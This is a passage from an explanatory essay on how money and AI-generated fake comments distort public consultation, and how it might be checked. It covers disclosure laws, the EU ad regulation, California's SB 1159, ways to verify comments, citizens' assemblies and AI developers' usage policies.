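Even if these laws survive, they are poorly suited to preventing bought persuasion. They allow a billionaire to spend his own money but stop residents from spending through a non-profit corporation they set up to oppose a warehouse. Montana also exempts news corporations, so a rich person could still buy a newspaper.

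Governments can instead give money to candidates who have little, which is one of the remedies Okun described. Buckley upheld a scheme for presidential primaries that matched only the first $250 of each person's donations. A candidate who raised $1 million from 4,000 people giving $250 each would receive another $1 million, while one who raised it from 1,000 people giving $1,000 each would receive $250,000. In return, candidates had to accept a spending cap. Leading presidential candidates now turn the money down because they can raise far more without it.

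### Making buyers say who they are

Disclosure rules are more likely to survive a legal challenge. Eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld rules that make political advertisers identify themselves, though a group can seek an exemption if its donors would probably face threats or harassment.

The European Union has gone furthest. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required paid political advertisements to carry a label and give access to a notice of who paid, how much, and whether the advertiser targeted particular people. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to target them online with personal data, and may not profile them by sensitive characteristics such as religion or political opinion. Sponsors from outside the EU can't buy political advertising in the three months before a vote. Fines can reach 6% of annual turnover.

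In response to an EU regulation meant to make paid persuasion visible, Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertisements in the EU. Meta announced the same in July 2025, and included advertisements about social issues. Both blamed legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. The regulation therefore removed much paid persuasion from the largest platforms.

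The platforms' withdrawal from political advertising stops a rich party from buying attention there, but it also stops a new party or small charity with few followers from reaching strangers. Established politicians can still post to their existing followers. A buyer willing to break the rules can still secretly pay influencers or run fake accounts, and has fewer honest advertisements to compete with. The regulation didn't require the platforms to withdraw, so better guidance or simpler duties for small advertisers might bring some of this advertising back.

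American rules on AI-made advertisements cover how an ad was made as well as who paid for it. Compliance is uneven. Fortune reported in October 2026 that more than 70% of the 220 videos the Wesleyan Media Project counted didn't disclose their use of AI. Some of these may have been legal, because rules differ by state.

California shows how narrow the legal options are. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill on public comments, also reviews three election laws from 2024. Courts blocked one that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive material before an election, and another that banned distributing certain deceptive material. The committee reports no such ruling against the third, which requires campaigns to disclose AI-altered material.

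Better compliance with AI-labeling rules might not achieve much, since labels don't seem to make written messages less persuasive, though they may make videos less so. The same label also applies to residents who use AI to draw a flooded street and to a committee that uses it to fake its opponent's voice. The payer's name is more useful to someone who wants to know whether money is behind a message, though viewers can learn very little from a name like American Mission.

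### Checking who wrote to the government

Anonymous or invented letters are a different problem, because an official may count each one as a different person's view. California responded with SB 1159, which Governor Newsom approved on September 30, 2026. Its author, State Senator Christopher Cabaldon, promoted it with the slogan "Public comment is not for sale in California", according to his office. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate.

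*SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026) provides that an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" under California's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. It also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own letters and requests if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". Like most California laws, it should take effect on January 1.

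The Assembly committee noted that no agency treated AI systems as people, so it wasn't clear what that part would change. The ban on faking participation is new, but it would cover only some of the tactics buyers have used.

| Tactic | Does the ban on faking participation with AI apply? |
|---|---|
| AI writes letters in the names of people who never agreed | Yes |
| Someone copies a template into letters from people who never agreed | No, though other laws against fraud might |
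| A simple script ticks boxes on a form, as in Britain's vaping consultation | Probably not, since such a script isn't AI as the law defines it |
| Real customers submit letters from a company's one-sided tool, as with Philip Morris | Probably not, since real people took part |

If CiviClick didn't use AI in Los Angeles, as it says, the ban wouldn't have applied there even if every disputed letter was forged. The sections on faked participation also set no penalty.

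Agencies may use software to check for AI, but the law refers them to tools that cover only some of it. The committee described these tools as identifying audio, images and video from AI services with more than a million monthly users. They could help detect a fake witness on a video call, but not an AI-written email or the output of a privately run model.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that officials would guess, without clear criteria, who was human, or would dismiss an inconvenient records request as machine-made. People may comment at California's local meetings under an alias, and an agency can't easily confirm that someone is real while letting them stay anonymous. After these objections, the committee added the protection for people's own use of AI. It should cover Sean Boyle's dictated letters, but a researcher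 who uses AI to send the same request to 400 cities can't be sure of counting as "ordinary".

The South Coast air district is considering its own checks. Takemura reports that it may build a secure portal for comments. It may also require human verification for every submission, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. In spring 2026, Takemura reports, no prosecutor had yet opened a formal investigation. The district had sent the rejected heater rules back to a committee without a timetable.

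How well this works depends on the check. Nader Afzalan, who teaches at Berkeley, suggests asking writers for their postcode or their stake in the issue. Answering takes residents almost no effort, but the question would hardly have hindered the companies that faked comments to the FCC, which already had real people's names and details. Confirming each letter with its supposed author is much harder to defeat, unless the campaign also controls the email address. But if the South Coast district had counted only confirmed letters, it would have discarded 170 of the 172 it checked, probably including some from real people who ignored the message.

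A check that stops a fixed share of fake letters fails when they are cheap to produce. Suppose 1,000 residents want to write and a company sends 1,000 fake letters. If a check stops 95% of the fake letters and puts off 40% of the residents, 600 real letters and 50 fake ones get through. If the company sends 20,000 fake letters, 1,000 get through and outnumber the real ones. Checks need to make each extra fake letter expensive, for example by requiring a separate verified identity for each letter.

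Ohio has done less. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) relays an August report that the state's regulators had done little about comments submitted in the names of people who hadn't authorised them or didn't exist. Catherine Turcer of Common Cause Ohio, a good-government group, wants them to act. Kowalski reports in Canary Media that the Ohio Power Siting Board acknowledged suspicious comments against the Crossroads Solar project but rejected the project because local governments opposed it. Ignoring fake comments at that last stage wouldn't help if they had already influenced the local officials, though nobody has shown that they did.

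### Weighing arguments and choosing citizens at random

Officials can make bought letters less useful by weighing the arguments in them instead of counting them. If 20,000 emails all contain the argument that heat pumps are expensive, officials have one argument to examine. Software can help with the reading. Healthcare Management's *Government-built AI tool reviews consultation responses for first time* describes the Scottish Government's use of a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic treatments. The tool proposed themes for each of six questions, officials corrected them, and the tool then sorted the responses by theme.

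Weighing arguments without counting how many people make them places little burden on honest participants, and a resident who is the only person to mention a flood is still heard. But officials lose evidence of how strongly people feel, and a report that lists how many responses fall under each theme reintroduces counting. A company can also pay for better arguments, or for enough different ones to keep an agency busy for months.

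A poll of randomly chosen citizens is harder to corrupt, because a company can't add invented people to it and has to change the minds of real ones. Suppose the South Coast district has 10 million adults and a company wants to move a poll by five percentage points. It would have to persuade 500,000 people. At Chen and colleagues' estimate of $74 each, this would cost $37 million, if that many would talk at all. By comparison, 20,000 comments would cost less than $10,000 at the FCC campaign's price.

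A citizens' assembly gives randomly chosen people time to hear evidence and question experts, whereas a poll records first impressions. Ireland convened an assembly of 99 citizens before its 2018 referendum on abortion. Assemblies are expensive, and a group that small can shift a result by about ten points through chance alone. People who accept the invitation may also differ from those who decline. If the members' names became public, a buyer could target all 99 for very little money. Everyone outside the assembly has to trust a group they didn't choose, so an assembly works better alongside open comments than as a replacement for them.

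### When AI developers refuse

An AI company, like a writer, can stop someone from buying influence by refusing to supply it. The main developers have set different limits. OpenAI's usage policy, as revised in October 2025, forbids political campaigning, lobbying and impersonation. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. Google's December 2024 policy forbids impersonating people to deceive others but has no general ban on campaigning.

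A broad ban on AI advocacy would restrict honest candidates and charities as well as front groups. It could cover both Ace Parsi's chatbots and a charity's letter to a senator. A ban on deception is fairer but harder to enforce, because a request often doesn't show who sent it. A novelist, a retired teacher or a lobbyist could each ask for a letter from a retired teacher who dislikes heat pumps. The company running the model can detect an account that requests 20,000 such letters, but only by monitoring what customers write.

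AI companies have enforced their rules unevenly. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended a developer that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate, for a committee supporting him. Yet dozens of congressional candidates have since paid for OpenAI subscriptions, and the models in Chen and colleagues' benchmark almost never refused to argue a side. The companies seem to rely more on acting against accounts they notice than on training models to refuse to make political arguments.

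Developers also can't enforce a policy on open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids impersonation without consent, but Meta can't monitor how people use copies on their own computers. Judging by Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a committee forced to switch from the best commercial model to a small Llama model would lose about a quarter of the persuasive effect. It would also need engineers to set the model up, which it can afford more easily than a residents' group can, so strict policies at the big companies might widen the gap between them.

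These companies also have political interests. OpenAI's policy restricts other people's lobbying, but the company funded a child safety coalition whose website didn't mention OpenAI. Voters can remove a legislator who writes unfair rules about persuasion, but they have no such power over a company's usage policy.

### The burden on people with little money

Many of these rules burden small groups more than the rich buyers they target. In *Citizens United*, the majority objected to laws that make speakers hire "a campaign finance attorney" before discussing politics. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club wants action against fake comments but fears that guardrails will discourage real people from commenting.

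Complying with a rule, like starting a campaign, can have a fixed cost that takes a larger share of a smaller budget. With AI, the residents' group that had $10,000 could start a campaign for $1,000. It would have $9,000 left against the developer's $99,000, which gives it about 8% of the influence. If a new rule also requires each side to spend $5,000 on legal advice, the group has $4,000 left and the developer has $94,000. The group's share falls by half, to about 4%, even though the rule is the same for both sides.

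Rules can put the duties on large payers and the firms they hire. A law could require any company that sends more than, say, 500 comments on a single issue to keep proof that each person agreed and to tell the agency who is paying. People who write their own letters wouldn't have to do anything. Under such a law, the South Coast district could have asked CiviClick for its records instead of waiting for 172 people to answer. Having no rules also hurts residents, because paid-for letters make their own count for less.

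Rich buyers will respond by splitting their spending, like the developer who divides $100,000 among ten groups. The Supreme Court considered a version of this problem in Buckley. Committees had to publish the names of people who gave more than $100 and keep records of anyone who gave more than $10, which made it harder to disguise a large gift as many small ones. The justices admitted that these thresholds were low and might discourage some citizens from taking part, and noted that Congress seemed to have copied them from disclosure laws going back to 1910. Legislators could set a much higher threshold for publishing names and still require private records below it, provided that they add together the spending of groups with the same funder.

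Such a law works only if there is a firm to regulate. The student who sent about 7 million fake comments to the FCC didn't hire one, and a company running an open model on its own computers wouldn't need to either. Agencies would therefore still need some way to check the person behind each comment, and would have to decide how many real residents they are willing to discourage from commenting.
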